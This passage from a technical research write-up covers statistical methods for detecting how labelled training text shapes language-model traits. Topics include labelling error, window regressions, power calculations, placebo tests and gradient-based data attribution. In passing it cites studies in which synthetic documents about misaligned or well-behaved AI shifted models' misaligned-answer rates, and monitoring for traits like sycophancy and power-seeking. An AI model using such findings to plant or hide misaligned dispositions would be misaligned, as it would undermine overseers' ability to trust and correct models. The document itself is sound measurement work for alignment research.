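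A broad category can also hide opposing effects. Suppose a window contains 3 percentage points more text about AI than usual, with 2 points from text that portrays AI as a threat and 1 point from text that portrays it as helpful. If each point of threatening text raises the share of hostile answers by 0.3 points and each point of helpful text lowers it by 0.6, the total effect is zero. The researcher would conclude that text about AI doesn't affect hostility, although both kinds do. This kind of cancellation is quite likely in practice, since Tice and colleagues found that stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI pushed a base model in opposite directions.

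Splitting the category by how the text portrays AI is the obvious solution, but it makes labelling errors more damaging, because the resulting categories are rarer and portrayal is harder to judge than subject.

### What labelling errors do to the estimate

Let p be the true share of documents in the category, s the detection rate (the chance that the labeller flags a document in the category) and f the false-positive rate (the chance that it flags any other document). The measured share is then

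q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 documents belong to a category (p = 1%), and a labeller finds 80% of those (s = 80%) but wrongly flags 1% of the rest (f = 1%). It correctly flags 800 of the 1,000 documents in the category and wrongly flags 990 of the other 99,000. The measured share is therefore 1.79%, and more than half of the flagged documents don't belong to the category.

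Now suppose that the trait changes by b for each unit of true share, and that a researcher fits a straight line to the changes in the trait against the measured shares. If the labelling errors have no effect on the trait, the slope of that line will on average be

b × (covariance of true and measured share) / (variance of measured share).

In shuffled training, the shares differ between windows only by chance. For windows of n documents, the covariance is (s − f)p(1 − p)/n and the variance is q(1 − q)/n. The n cancels, so the slope shrinks to this fraction of its true size:

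(s − f)p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)].

In the example, this is 0.79 × 0.01 × 0.99 / (0.0179 × 0.9821), or about 0.445. This is also the difference between the share of flagged documents that belong to the category, about 44.7 percent, and the share of unflagged documents that do, about 0.2 percent. Perfect labels would give a difference of 100 percentage points instead of 44.5.

Labeling errors also make the estimate noisier relative to its size. The squared correlation between true and measured share is (s − f) times the shrinkage, here 0.79 × 0.445, or about 0.35. When the category explains only a small part of the trait's movement, the researcher therefore needs 1/0.35, or about 2.8, times as many windows to get the same relative precision as with perfect labels. A Pythia run has only 143 regular windows, which would then give about the same relative precision as 50 perfectly labeled ones.

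| True share | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Measured share | Slope, as a fraction of its true size | Windows needed, compared with perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 1% | 1.79% | 0.44 | 2.8 times |
| 1% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.60% | 0.83 | 2.4 times |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 5.95% | 0.17 | 6.3 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1% | 8.90% | 0.88 | 1.4 times |

For a rare category, false positives do more damage than missed documents. A labeller that misses half the category but rarely flags anything else (second row) is better than one that finds 80 percent of it with a 1 percent false-positive rate. A labeller that finds everything but has a 5 percent false-positive rate (third row) is the worst of the four. So a list that works well for removing AI text from a corpus could be a poor choice for studying when that text appeared in a model's training.

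The formula doesn't apply when developers change the share on purpose, as they do between stages. Those differences can be far larger than chance variation. In the example, the measured share then moves by only 0.79 points for each one-point change in the true share, so the estimated slope is about 27 percent too large instead of too small. This assumes the error rates are the same in both stages, which may not be true.

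### Political content in open training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough comparison of labelled training text with a diffuse trait, in this case political leaning, in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They studied OLMo 2 13B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B, whose training data are public. They drew random samples of 200,000 to 300,000 documents from each pretraining corpus and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In Dolma, 4.2 percent of the sampled documents were left-leaning and 1.5 percent were right-leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 2.3 to about 12.

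The Llama model then labeled each left- or right-leaning document by whether it supported, opposed or did neither for each of eight policies, such as restricting migration or expanding the welfare state. The score for each policy was (S − O)/(S + O), where S and O are the numbers of supporting and opposing documents.

The researchers measured the models' own stances using 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. They put each statement to the models in 72 versions, varying both the statement and the instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement.

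Across the eight issues, the correlation between the documents' scores and the models' scores averaged 0.87 over seven pairings of a model with a dataset. This is high, but each correlation rests on only eight points, which gives a value of 0.87 a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.98. Five of the seven pairings are stages of OLMo 2, so they are far from independent. For Pythia, the correlation was 0.63 and not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to the model's inconsistent answers.

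The labels are also fairly rough. For policy stances, the labeller's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 65 percent, ranging from 83 percent for migration to 53 percent for law and order. Two human annotators had an average kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only 0.59, so part of the problem is that people also disagree about the labels.

The left–right labels show that error rates can differ greatly between kinds of text. Ceron and colleagues tested the labeller on 4,434 news articles, where it called 14.1 percent of the neutral ones left-leaning, but it called only 4.2 percent of all Dolma documents left-leaning. Unless the labeller does worse than chance, the measured share can't be lower than the false-positive rate, so that rate must be below 4.2 percent on Dolma. A lower rate is plausible because most web pages have nothing to do with politics. But the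 exact rate is unknown, which leaves the true share of left-leaning documents very uncertain. If the labeller detects 66 percent of them, as it did for news, the true share is about 5 percent with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, and about 2 percent with a false-positive rate of 3 percent.

Training documents and test statements can share a topic label but cover different subjects. For example, the documents in the pretraining corpora tended to oppose an open foreign policy, while the models supported it. However, the test statements on this issue were mostly about the European Union, whereas the documents were mostly about subjects such as the Middle East, the war in Ukraine and US trade.

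The study supports the idea that training text shapes a model's political stances, but it can't show when the model acquired them. The correlation is across issues, and each corpus has a single score per issue that would be the same if the training order were reversed. The corpora are also too similar for the comparison to identify which one a model was trained on. Their scores correlate at 0.97 to 0.99, so Pythia's stances would probably fit Dolma, which it wasn't trained on, about as well as they fit the Pile. Stretches of a single shuffled corpus should be even more alike. A timing study would need stances measured at many checkpoints and training data whose political mix changed over time.

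### Checking the labels before using them

A researcher should label some documents by hand from early, middle and late windows to compare error rates. In shuffled pretraining, the rates should be about the same throughout, so a difference suggests a mistake in the labelling or the data order. The text changes between training stages, and the error rates can change with it. If the true share stayed at 1 percent but the false-positive rate rose from 1 to 2 percent, the measured share would rise from 1.79 to 2.78 percent, and the researcher would wrongly infer a large increase in exposure.

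The sample should draw separately from flagged and unflagged documents. Two hundred flagged documents are enough to estimate, to within about 7 percentage points, the share that really belongs in the category. Missed documents are much harder to count, because in the earlier example 1,000 unflagged documents would contain only about two. An alternative is to take pages from websites known to belong to the category and count how many the labeller finds, as Essential-Web did for mathematics. Those pages tend to be the obvious cases, so this method will probably overestimate the share that the labeller finds overall.

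The next check is to vary the threshold. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) filtered toxic text at five thresholds between 0.3 and 0.95, and also tried an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents. In a timing study, a stricter threshold should usually give a steeper slope, because it reduces false positives. Going from the first row of the table to the second, for instance, would nearly double the slope. A steeper slope doesn't prove an effect, since a stricter threshold also selects more extreme text, which may affect the model more. But if the estimate changes sign between neighboring thresholds, it is probably noise.

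Finally, the researcher should repeat the analysis with a category that shouldn't matter. For attitudes toward AI, WebOrganizer's Food & Dining pages would work, since they make up 3.6 percent of its corpus and have little to do with AI. If these pages seem to change the model's attitudes toward AI as much as text about AI does, the method is detecting something other than the effect of topic. The researcher should choose the irrelevant category in advance, because among 24 topics with no effect, about one would pass a 5 percent significance test by chance.

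## Relating content density between checkpoints to changes in the trait

A window's content density is the share of its sequences or tokens that belong to the labelled category. A regression can test whether the trait rose more in windows with a higher density. But in a shuffled run every window contains almost the same mix of text, so there is little variation in density for the regression to use.

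A similar approach did work for factual knowledge. For each Pythia checkpoint, Biderman and colleagues counted how often the names and terms in a trivia question had appeared in the training text up to that point. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with these counts after about step 65,000. But they could compare many questions at the same checkpoint, and some names are far more common than others. A trait with only one score per checkpoint has to be compared across training windows instead.

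### The window regression

Let Y_t be the trait score in percent at the end of window t, and let x_t be the density in that window in percentage points. The model is

Y_t − Y_{t−1} = a + b₀x_t + b₁x_{t−1} + … + b_L x_{t−L} + c·z_t + e_t.

The constant a absorbs any steady drift in the score. The coefficient b₀ is the immediate effect of one extra percentage point of density, and b₁ to b_L are the further changes the same text causes one to L windows later. The term z_t stands for other differences between windows, such as the densities of other categories, and e_t is noise.

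The lagged terms matter because an effect can fade. Banaei and colleagues found that the effect of one exposure on a document's own likelihood fell to 68 percent of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39 percent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. One of their updates covers as many tokens as a Pythia step, so a thousand updates correspond to one Pythia window. If a trait faded at the same rate and the text in one window raised the score by 1 point, b₀ would be 1 and the lagged coefficients would be negative. After about 14 windows, b₀ and the lagged coefficients would add up to 0.19, which is the lasting effect. Reporting b₀ alone would overstate that effect about fivefold.

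Fourteen separate lag coefficients are a lot to estimate from 143 windows. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they study how a hot or cold day affects deaths over the following weeks. Gasparrini, Armstrong and Kenward (2010), in *Distributed lag non-linear models*, note that estimates of a separate coefficient for each day are often very imprecise, because neighboring days have similar temperatures. They therefore constrain the coefficients to follow a smooth curve.

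In the simplest curve, a fixed share of the remaining effect fades in each window, as in the model that *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) analyzes, so two numbers can replace the whole set of lags. Banaei's figures don't fit this curve very well, since the loss is more than 20 percent per thousand updates at first but averages about 11 percent over the whole span. The falling learning rate may be part of the reason. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which describes a model that retrieves web pages by generating their identifiers, accounts for the learning rate by tracking forgetting against its cumulative total since the last exposure. The model had half forgotten a training pair when this total reached about 0.42, and had forgotten it above about 0.56. Spacing the lags by cumulative learning rate instead of by steps would be worth trying for traits too.

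b₀ measures the effect of the text only if nothing else that changes the trait, apart from what z_t accounts for, rises and falls with the text's density. The model also assumes that a percentage point of density has the same effect in every window and at every level of the trait, which is only roughly true. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* reports that parameters change more between early checkpoints than between late ones, so early windows probably have larger immediate effects. A simple correction is to multiply each density by the window's average learning rate. The effect also depends on the current score. If one percentage point of some text lowers the score from 45 to 9 percent, a second can't lower it by another 36 points. When density varies a lot, modeling the log-odds of the score is safer.

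Noise in one checkpoint's score also affects two windows. If the score is too high by chance, it produces a false rise in the window before the checkpoint and a false fall in the window after. Adding the previous score to the regression to capture fading is therefore risky, because a score that is high by chance tends to be followed by a fall that looks just like fading.

### Why shuffled windows are nearly identical

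If chance alone decides which sequences go into a window, and a share p of all sequences belongs to the category, then the density in a window of n sequences has a standard deviation of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A Pythia window has 1,024,000 sequences. A category that makes up 1 percent of the text therefore averages 10,240 sequences per window and varies by about 101 sequences, or 1 percent of that average.

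| Share of the text | Average sequences per window | Standard deviation (sequences) | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,024 | 32 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 10,240 | 101 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 102,400 | 304 | 0.030 |
| 50% | 512,000 | 506 | 0.049 |

Larger categories vary more in absolute terms, but the variation peaks at only 0.05 points, for a category that makes up half of the text.

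In document-level analysis, a single document goes from unseen to seen, which is the largest possible change in exposure. This is a big part of why Banaei and colleagues could detect an effect with 13 pairs of documents. By contrast, a window with an unusually high density of text about AI has perhaps 100 or 200 more sequences about AI than the usual 10,240, and by step 60,000 the model has already trained on about 600,000 such sequences.

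*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) gives a sense of how little one random sample differs from another. The researchers finished training a 1.6-billion-parameter model three times from the 90 percent mark, each time on a different sample of about 16 billion tokens (nearly eight Pythia windows) from the same corpus. The three models averaged 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6 on ten benchmarks. Scores on individual benchmarks had standard deviations of up to 0.9 points, though some of that is probably checkpoint variation. The experiment didn't measure any of the traits discussed here, but there is no obvious reason they would be more sensitive to the choice of sample.

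### An illustrative power calculation

Even a very large effect would be undetectable under these conditions. Tice and colleagues lowered a model's rate of misaligned answers from 45 to 9 percent by adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, equal to about 1 percent of the training text. That is a drop of 36 percentage points for each percentage point of content over a whole run. The calculation below applies this effect to a Pythia run. It is only illustrative, because the two model suites differ in their data and in how long they were trained.

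If a researcher measures the trait with 2,671 two-choice questions, as Tice and colleagues did, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of √(0.25/2,671), or 0.97 percentage points. If the errors at different checkpoints are independent, the change in score between two checkpoints has a standard error √2 times as large, or 1.37 points.

The t-statistic is the estimated slope divided by its standard error. A result is significant at the 5 percent level when t is about 2 or more. As Armstrong, Gasparrini and colleagues (2020), in *Sample size issues in time series regressions of counts on environmental exposures*, explain, an effect has to be 2.8 standard errors in size for a study to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. In a regression without lags, the expected value is

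t = (effect per window × standard deviation of density × √number of windows) / noise in one change.

If the effect adds up evenly over 143 windows, one extra percentage point in a single window changes the score by 36/143, or 0.25 points. The expected t is then 0.25 × 0.0098 × √143 / 1.37, which is about 0.02.

| Assumption | Effect of one percentage point in one window | Standard deviation of density | Expected t |
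|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled text, effects add up evenly | 0.25 points | 0.0098 | 0.02 |
| Shuffled text, every window as sensitive as the end of training | 1.5 points | 0.0098 | 0.13 |
| Shuffled text, every window has the whole run's effect | 36 points | 0.0098 | 3.1 |
| Density varies much more, effects add up evenly | 0.25 points | 1.27 | 2.8 |

The second row allows for effects that do not add up evenly. Tice and colleagues found that adding 500 million tokens of the synthetic text at the very end of base-model training changed the base model's behavior at least as much as spreading about ten times that amount over the run. In a Pythia window, 500 million tokens would be a density of 24 percent, so the effect is at least 1.5 points per percentage point of density. Small doses may be more effective per token than large ones, but they would have to be more than 20 times as effective to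 raise t to 2.8. The third row would require nearly all of one window's effect to fade during the next, which contradicts most of what is known about how long training effects last.

Independent errors are a pessimistic assumption, since every checkpoint answers the same questions. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge stayed within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.4 points per checkpoint, which would raise the first row's t to 0.05, still far too small. Tests with two possible answers may also be noisier. *Olmo 3* explains that the developers dropped some of them because models usually swung between giving the more common answer and the less common one.

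More questions wouldn't solve the problem. To reach 80 percent power under even addition, the researcher would need about 45 million questions per checkpoint, and checkpoint variation would remain. Both Heineman and colleagues and *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) found that averaging neighboring checkpoints reduces noise. However, an average over five checkpoints spans several windows, so the timing becomes less precise.

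With even addition and 143 windows, density has to vary by about 1.3 percentage points between windows (last row of the table), roughly 130 times as much as shuffling produces. For example, half of the windows could contain none of the text, and it could make up 2.5 percent of each of the others. Labelling errors would increase the variation needed.

### When shorter windows help

A run with more frequent checkpoints would have more windows, and each would vary more in density because it contains fewer sequences. Both seem helpful, but each window would also have a smaller effect. Suppose that N sequences are divided into K windows, and that B is the effect of one percentage point over the whole run. Each window then has an effect of B/K, its density has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)K/N), and the regression gains a factor of √K from the number of windows. When these are multiplied, K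 cancels out:

t = B√(p(1 − p)/N) / s,

where s is the noise in one change. For the illustrative Pythia run, the numerator is only 0.03 points, however many checkpoints there are.

Window length can therefore matter only through s. If ε is the error in one checkpoint's score, and ω is the standard deviation of the lasting random changes that build up over the whole run, then

s² = 2ε² + ω²/K.

When evaluation error dominates, s is the same for long and short windows, so shorter windows add nothing. When accumulated training noise dominates, s is proportional to 1/√K and t is proportional to √K, so four times as many windows would double t.

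Suppose training noise totals 10 points over the run and ε is 0.97. With 143 windows, ω²/K is 0.7 and 2ε² is 1.9, so evaluation error is already the larger source of variance. Saving ten times as many checkpoints would raise t by only 15 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues derive a similar result for studies of pollution and deaths. In their simplest model, precision depends on the total number of deaths and on how much the exposure varies, but not on the number of days. A year with about 60 deaths a day therefore gives the same precision as ten years with about 6 a day.

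A researcher could make better use of frequent checkpoints by relating the score, instead of its changes, to the total amount of category text so far. This averages the evaluation error over many checkpoints. In the illustrative run, it would raise t to about 0.1 after removing a straight-line trend. But both series drift slowly, and two unrelated drifting series often correlate by chance. Ordinary standard errors don't account for this, so false positives are likely.

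### Where density does vary

The largest differences in density are usually between training stages. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists the sources for OLMo 2. Pretraining used web pages, code, academic papers, arXiv, mathematical web pages, proofs, and Wikipedia with Wikibooks. Midtraining kept only the web pages (after further filtering), the academic papers, and Wikipedia with Wikibooks, and added instruction data, Stack Exchange posts, and curated math. The density of a category such as text about AI could easily change by a percentage point or more between stages like these.

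A curriculum, in which developers order the text deliberately, can produce even larger differences. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) describes an extreme case, comparing a model trained on long runs of batches from a single domain, such as GitHub, court opinions or Hacker News, with one trained on the same text in shuffled order. If all ten domains are the same size and each window holds only one, a domain's density is either 0 or 100 percent, and its standard deviation across windows is 30 percentage points. The density of text about AI would vary less, but probably still by several points, since Hacker News surely discusses AI more than court opinions do.

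Imperfect shuffling is a less promising source of variation. If a category's sequences arrive in clumps of m, the standard deviation rises by a factor of √m. For a 1 percent category to vary by 1.3 points, each clump would need about 17,000 sequences, enough to fill 16 consecutive Pythia batches. Smaller clumps are still worth looking for because they would indicate a problem with the data. Over 143 windows, the observed standard deviation should be within about 12 percent of the formula's value. A larger difference suggests that the shuffling was incomplete or that the labeller's error rate changed during the run.

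### A fair comparison or a strong one

When the training data is in random order, the density of a content category is unrelated to anything else that changes during training, except by chance. This makes it fair to compare density with changes in the trait, but density varies far too little for the comparison to detect a realistic effect. A planned order can make density vary enough, but developers who change the density of one category also change other things at the same time.

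Midtraining can change several training conditions at once. In Tice and colleagues' models, it restarted the learning rate schedule, extended the context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, and added long documents and multiple-choice questions. The batch size also changed in OLMo 3's midtraining. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lists checkpoints up to step 1,413,814 for pretraining and step 47,600 for midtraining. Dividing the number of tokens in each stage by its steps gives about 4.2 million tokens per step in pretraining and 2.1 million in midtraining.

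A regression can't separate the effects of these changes, even with hundreds of windows, because they all happened at the same time. The windows before the switch are nearly identical to one another, as are the windows after it, so the researcher is in effect comparing two periods.

Adding an indicator for the stage to z_t removes the variation that made the comparison strong, so it doesn't help. Armstrong and colleagues call the variation left after adjusting for other variables the usable variation. In their London example, adjusting for season, weather and ozone reduced the standard deviation of daily particle pollution from 9.7 to 7.6 micrograms per cubic meter. In a training run where text about AI rises from 1 to 3 percent at midtraining, adjusting for the stage would leave only the chance variation within each stage, around a hundredth of a percentage point in windows of Pythia's size.

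Without such an adjustment, the estimate can even have the wrong sign. Tice and colleagues trained one model on synthetic documents about misaligned AI in both pretraining and midtraining. The model seemed to become more aligned during midtraining, even though it was training on more of these documents. The researchers don't have an explanation. Someone with only this run's checkpoints might have concluded that documents about misaligned AI make models more aligned.

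Octen-WebGR faced the same trade-off on a smaller scale. It tested whether the model retains a training pair better if the pair comes late in training, when little total learning rate remains. Some of the pairs had been curated, so it measured the effect only on the others, whose positions were random. This worked because retention can be measured separately for each pair, which isn't possible for a trait.

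A developer could make the comparison both fair and strong by flipping a coin for each window to decide whether it gets none of the text or 2.5 percent, with everything else unchanged. This has to be done during training, so for a finished run the closest option is a partial rerun like the one in *Rewriting History*.

### Placebo tests and control categories

If a regression produces a significant slope, several checks can show whether to believe it. The simplest is a permutation test, in which the researcher randomly reassigns the 143 densities to windows, refits the regression, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these slopes that are at least as far from zero as the real one. If the training data was shuffled, every assignment was about equally likely, so the test doesn't require the noise to have a particular distribution. In a run with several stages, the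 researcher should permute only within stages. If the effect then disappears, as it often will, the evidence for it came from the difference between stages.

Another check uses future density as a placebo. Text in window t + 1 can't have affected the score at the end of window t, so the coefficient on x_{t+1} should be near zero. In a shuffled run, a coefficient clearly different from zero most likely means that the researcher matched checkpoints to the wrong windows. In a planned run, it could also mean that something else affects both density and the trait.

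Public health researchers use this test for the same purpose. *Integrating causal inference and machine learning to quantify climate-malaria relationships* reports that next month's rainfall and temperature "predicted" this month's malaria in every estimate, a sign that the analysis had missed some confounding factor. Lu and Lu (2026), in *Paradoxical PM2.5-longevity estimates in global country panels*, examined a regression in which people seemed to live 0.41 years longer for every additional 10 micrograms per cubic meter of particle pollution, contrary to a great deal of other evidence. Pollution two years in the future also seemed to lengthen lives, by 0.30 years. When they related yearly changes in life expectancy to yearly changes in pollution, the apparent benefit fell to almost exactly zero.

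Their study also shows a weakness of the placebo. Pollution changes slowly, so future pollution is partly a stand-in for current pollution. With both in the model, the effect of future pollution fell to 0.15 years and was no longer significant. Density in a planned run also changes slowly, because most windows are followed by another from the same stage. A researcher should therefore include current and future density together, and shouldn't treat a failed placebo test as proof that the whole effect is false. Shuffled runs don't have this problem, because one window's density barely predicts the next one's.

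The shares of all categories add up to 100 percent, so a window with more text about AI has less of something else, and b₀ compares text about AI with whatever it replaced. Including the densities of the categories most likely to matter, such as fiction or programming, as controls makes that comparison clearer. The researcher should also run the same regression for every other category. If text about AI has only the fifth-largest t-statistic out of 24 topics, there is little reason to single it out.

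Another useful check is to test an outcome that the text shouldn't affect, such as accuracy at simple arithmetic. If text about AI seems to improve arithmetic, the regression is probably picking up a general change in the model. *Short term exposure to air pollution and mortality in the US* combines such an outcome with a check that uses pollution measured after the death, and the two checks can catch different problems.

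### Reporting a null result as a bound

In a shuffled run, the slope will most likely not differ significantly from zero. This does not show that the text had no effect. The researcher should report a confidence interval and convert it into the effect over a whole run, so that readers can see which effects the data exclude.

In the illustrative Pythia run, the standard error of the slope is 1.37 / (0.0098 × √143), or about 11.6 points per percentage point in one window. The 95 percent interval therefore extends about 23 points on either side of the estimate. Under even addition, that is about 3,300 points per percentage point over the whole run, on a scale from 0 to 100, so a null result would rule out only effects that are already impossible. If density varied by 1.27 percentage points instead, the whole-run interval would extend 25 points on either side. A slope near zero would then rule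 out an effect of 36 points, but not one of 20.

If effects fade, a small interval around b₀ gives little information about the lasting effect, so the researcher should also report an interval for the sum of the lagged coefficients. Labelling errors shrink the slope in a shuffled run, so the researcher must widen the bound on the effect to match.

Estimating the regression's power doesn't require a trait score for every checkpoint. The densities come from the labelled text, and a dozen or so checkpoints are enough for a rough estimate of the noise. For more complicated regression models, the researcher can add an artificial effect of known size to simulated scores and count how often the regression detects it. *Power estimation using simulations for air pollution time-series studies* recommends such simulations for planning pollution research. If the regression rarely detects even an implausibly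 large effect, evaluating the remaining checkpoints for this purpose is pointless.

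## Measuring the effect of individual batches

A category's share of the text varies far more from batch to batch than from window to window. If 1 percent of the text is about AI, a Pythia batch of 1,024 sequences contains about 10 sequences on AI, give or take 3. The share varies by about 31 percent of its average, compared with 1 percent for a window. A researcher could test the trait before and after every batch and check whether it changes more after batches with more text about AI.

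One batch has a tiny effect. The 36-point effect in the illustrative Pythia run averages 0.00025 points per step over 143,000 steps. Three extra sequences about AI would move the score by less than 0.0001 points, far below the test's sampling error. Studying individual batches therefore requires either a much more precise probe or a way to calculate their effects without measuring them.

### Getting a model for every step

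Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a researcher who wants a model for every step has to save a checkpoint after each step of a new run or replay part of an old run. In a replay, the researcher loads a checkpoint, trains on the published batches in their original order and runs the probe after each step. This takes less storage because the researcher can discard each copy of the model after testing it. At two bytes per parameter, a 12-billion-parameter model takes up 24 gigabytes, so saving a thousand copies would take 24 terabytes.

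A faithful replay also needs the optimizer's state. Developers usually train language models with AdamW, a version of the Adam optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter. Leaving out a correction that matters mainly in the first steps, each update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η · m / (√v + ε).

Here g is the gradient of the batch's loss, η is the learning rate, λ sets how strongly the parameters θ shrink at each step, and ε is a small constant. If the developers released only θ, a researcher could approximate m and v by computing gradients on the batches just before the checkpoint. With β₂ = 0.95, a common setting, the last 60 batches supply about 95 percent of the weight in v. The parameters at the end of the replay should closely match the next public checkpoint.

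The running average m also makes a simple before-and-after comparison misleading. With β₁ = 0.9, a batch's own gradient has 10 percent of the weight in the update right after it, and earlier batches have the rest. The batch delivers about 65 percent of its total push within 10 steps and 90 percent within 22. To isolate one batch, the researcher can replay that stretch of training twice, once with the batch and once with a substitute, and compare the two models 20 or 30 steps later.

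### Three kinds of probe

The most direct way to measure a batch's effect is to have the model answer prompts and a judge score the answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how small a change such a test can detect. Kaplan compared two independent samples from the same model, where the difference should be zero, and then fine-tuned models on medical advice with a growing share of harmful answers. With about 30 questions per trait, most of them in six wordings, the test reliably detected shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the model's own variability, so asking more questions would help more than using a better judge. But a shift of a few percentage points is tens of thousands of times the effect of one batch.

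A second option is to write the answers in advance and measure how likely the model is to give them:

T = average over prompts of [ ln p(trait answer) − ln p(opposite answer) ].

This involves no sampling, so the same model always gives the same T, apart from rounding errors, and very small changes become visible. However, T can change without any noticeable change in behavior. If T rises from −8 to −7, the odds of the trait answer against its opposite almost triple, but the trait answer is still about a thousand times less likely.

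The third probe projects the model's activations onto a persona vector. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) did this every 10 steps while fine-tuning four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and projected the average activation onto seven fixed directions, including sycophancy and power-seeking. A statistical model fitted to other fine-tuning runs then used the seven projections to predict whether more than 6 percent of the checkpoint's answers were misaligned. It missed 1.8 percent of the checkpoints above that threshold and wrongly flagged 2.0 percent of those below it.

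| Probe | Noise | Cost of one test | Distance from behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled behavior | High | Hundreds of generated answers and a judge | None, for the prompts in the test |
| Log-probability of written answers | Almost none for fixed prompts | One pass through the model per answer | Moderate, because the model may never write those answers |
| Projection onto a persona vector | Almost none for fixed prompts and a fixed direction | One pass through the model per prompt | Largest, because the probe doesn't look at answers at all |

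Even with a noise-free probe, the comparison between batches would fail because the other 1,014 or so sequences in each batch also change the score. In the illustrative run, where random training changes total 10 points, a perfect measurement after every step would raise the expected t-statistic only to about 1.1, below the 2.8 needed.

### Calculating each document's contribution

The researcher can avoid comparing batches by calculating what each sequence contributes. The gradient of T, written ∇T, points in the direction in parameter space that raises the trait score fastest. With plain gradient descent, a batch B moves the parameters by −η∇L_B, where L_B is the batch's average loss. For a small step, the change in the trait score is therefore

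ΔT ≈ −η ∇T · ∇L_B.

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the dot product is positive and training on the batch lowers the trait. If they point in opposite directions, training raises it. The loss is an average over b sequences, so the change splits into one term per sequence:

ΔT ≈ −(η/b) × sum over sequences of ∇T · ∇L_i.

Adding up the terms for one category gives

contribution of category k = −η × p_k × (average of ∇T · ∇L_i in category k),

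where p_k is the category's share of the batch.

Suppose a batch of 1,024 sequences includes ten about AI, and let each sequence's score be −η∇T · ∇L_i. The ten sequences have an average score of 0.05, so together they raise the trait score T by 10 × 0.05/1,024, or about 0.0005. The other sequences' scores average zero with a standard deviation of 0.02, so together they typically move T up or down by about 0.0006. T could therefore easily fall after this batch even though the text about AI raised it. Testing the model before and after the batch shows only the total change, while the formula separates the two contributions.

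Ten sequences are too few for a reliable average. If scores within the category have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.063, which is larger than the average. But the researcher can score 1,000 sequences about AI from elsewhere in the corpus at the same checkpoint, which reduces the error to 0.006. Those scores estimate the effect each sequence would have had if the model had trained on it at that point. The calculation therefore doesn't depend on chance differences in density between batches, which is its main advantage over the window regression.

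The formula works for any trait score with a gradient. In *Concept Influence*, the target can be a loss summed over many test answers, so log-probability probes and projections both qualify. The researcher can't compute a gradient this way for a judge's scores of sampled answers.

### From TracIn to current methods

The formula comes from TracIn, which Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. They defined a training example's influence on a test example as the total fall in the test example's loss during the steps that used the training example. If each step used only one example, these influences would add up exactly to the total fall in that loss. With larger batches, there is no obvious way to divide a step's effect among the examples in the batch, so they used the gradient formula.

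They also tested the approximation by comparing the predicted and actual change in loss at each step. The correlation was very high, at 0.978, but the network had only 240,000 parameters and recognized handwritten digits, and they had chosen low learning rates and large batches to reduce noise.

The practical version of TracIn computes gradients only at saved checkpoints and adds up the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that using only some checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) extends the sum to a whole dataset, as a category score requires. It also notes that a few examples with unusually large gradients can receive too much influence. For a category such as text about AI, a handful of garbled pages could dominate the average, so it is worth checking whether the result holds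 without the most extreme scores.

A more serious problem is the assumption of plain gradient descent, which *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) called unrealistic. Adam divides each parameter's update by √v, where v is a running average of that parameter's squared gradients, so parameters whose gradients are usually small get relatively larger updates. This can reverse the sign of a score. For example, if a model has two parameters, ∇T = (1, 1) and a document's gradient is (3, −2), the dot product is 1, so the document lowers the trait under plain gradient descent. If √v is 10 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the scaled gradient is (0.3, −2), the dot product is −1.7, and the document raises the trait.

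The division into documents also becomes approximate, because each document's gradient affects v and therefore the scaling of every other document's gradient. The shrinkage term λ also changes the parameters, independently of the documents in the batch.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much the accuracy of an attribution formula depends on the optimizer it assumes. They left one example out of a single update, repeated the rest of the training and recorded how the final loss changed. They compared these true effects with estimates from two formulas, one that assumes plain gradient descent and one that follows AdamW's updates. The table shows the estimates' rank correlations with the true effects, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

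| Model and training data | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining on WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining on WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning on Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning on Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

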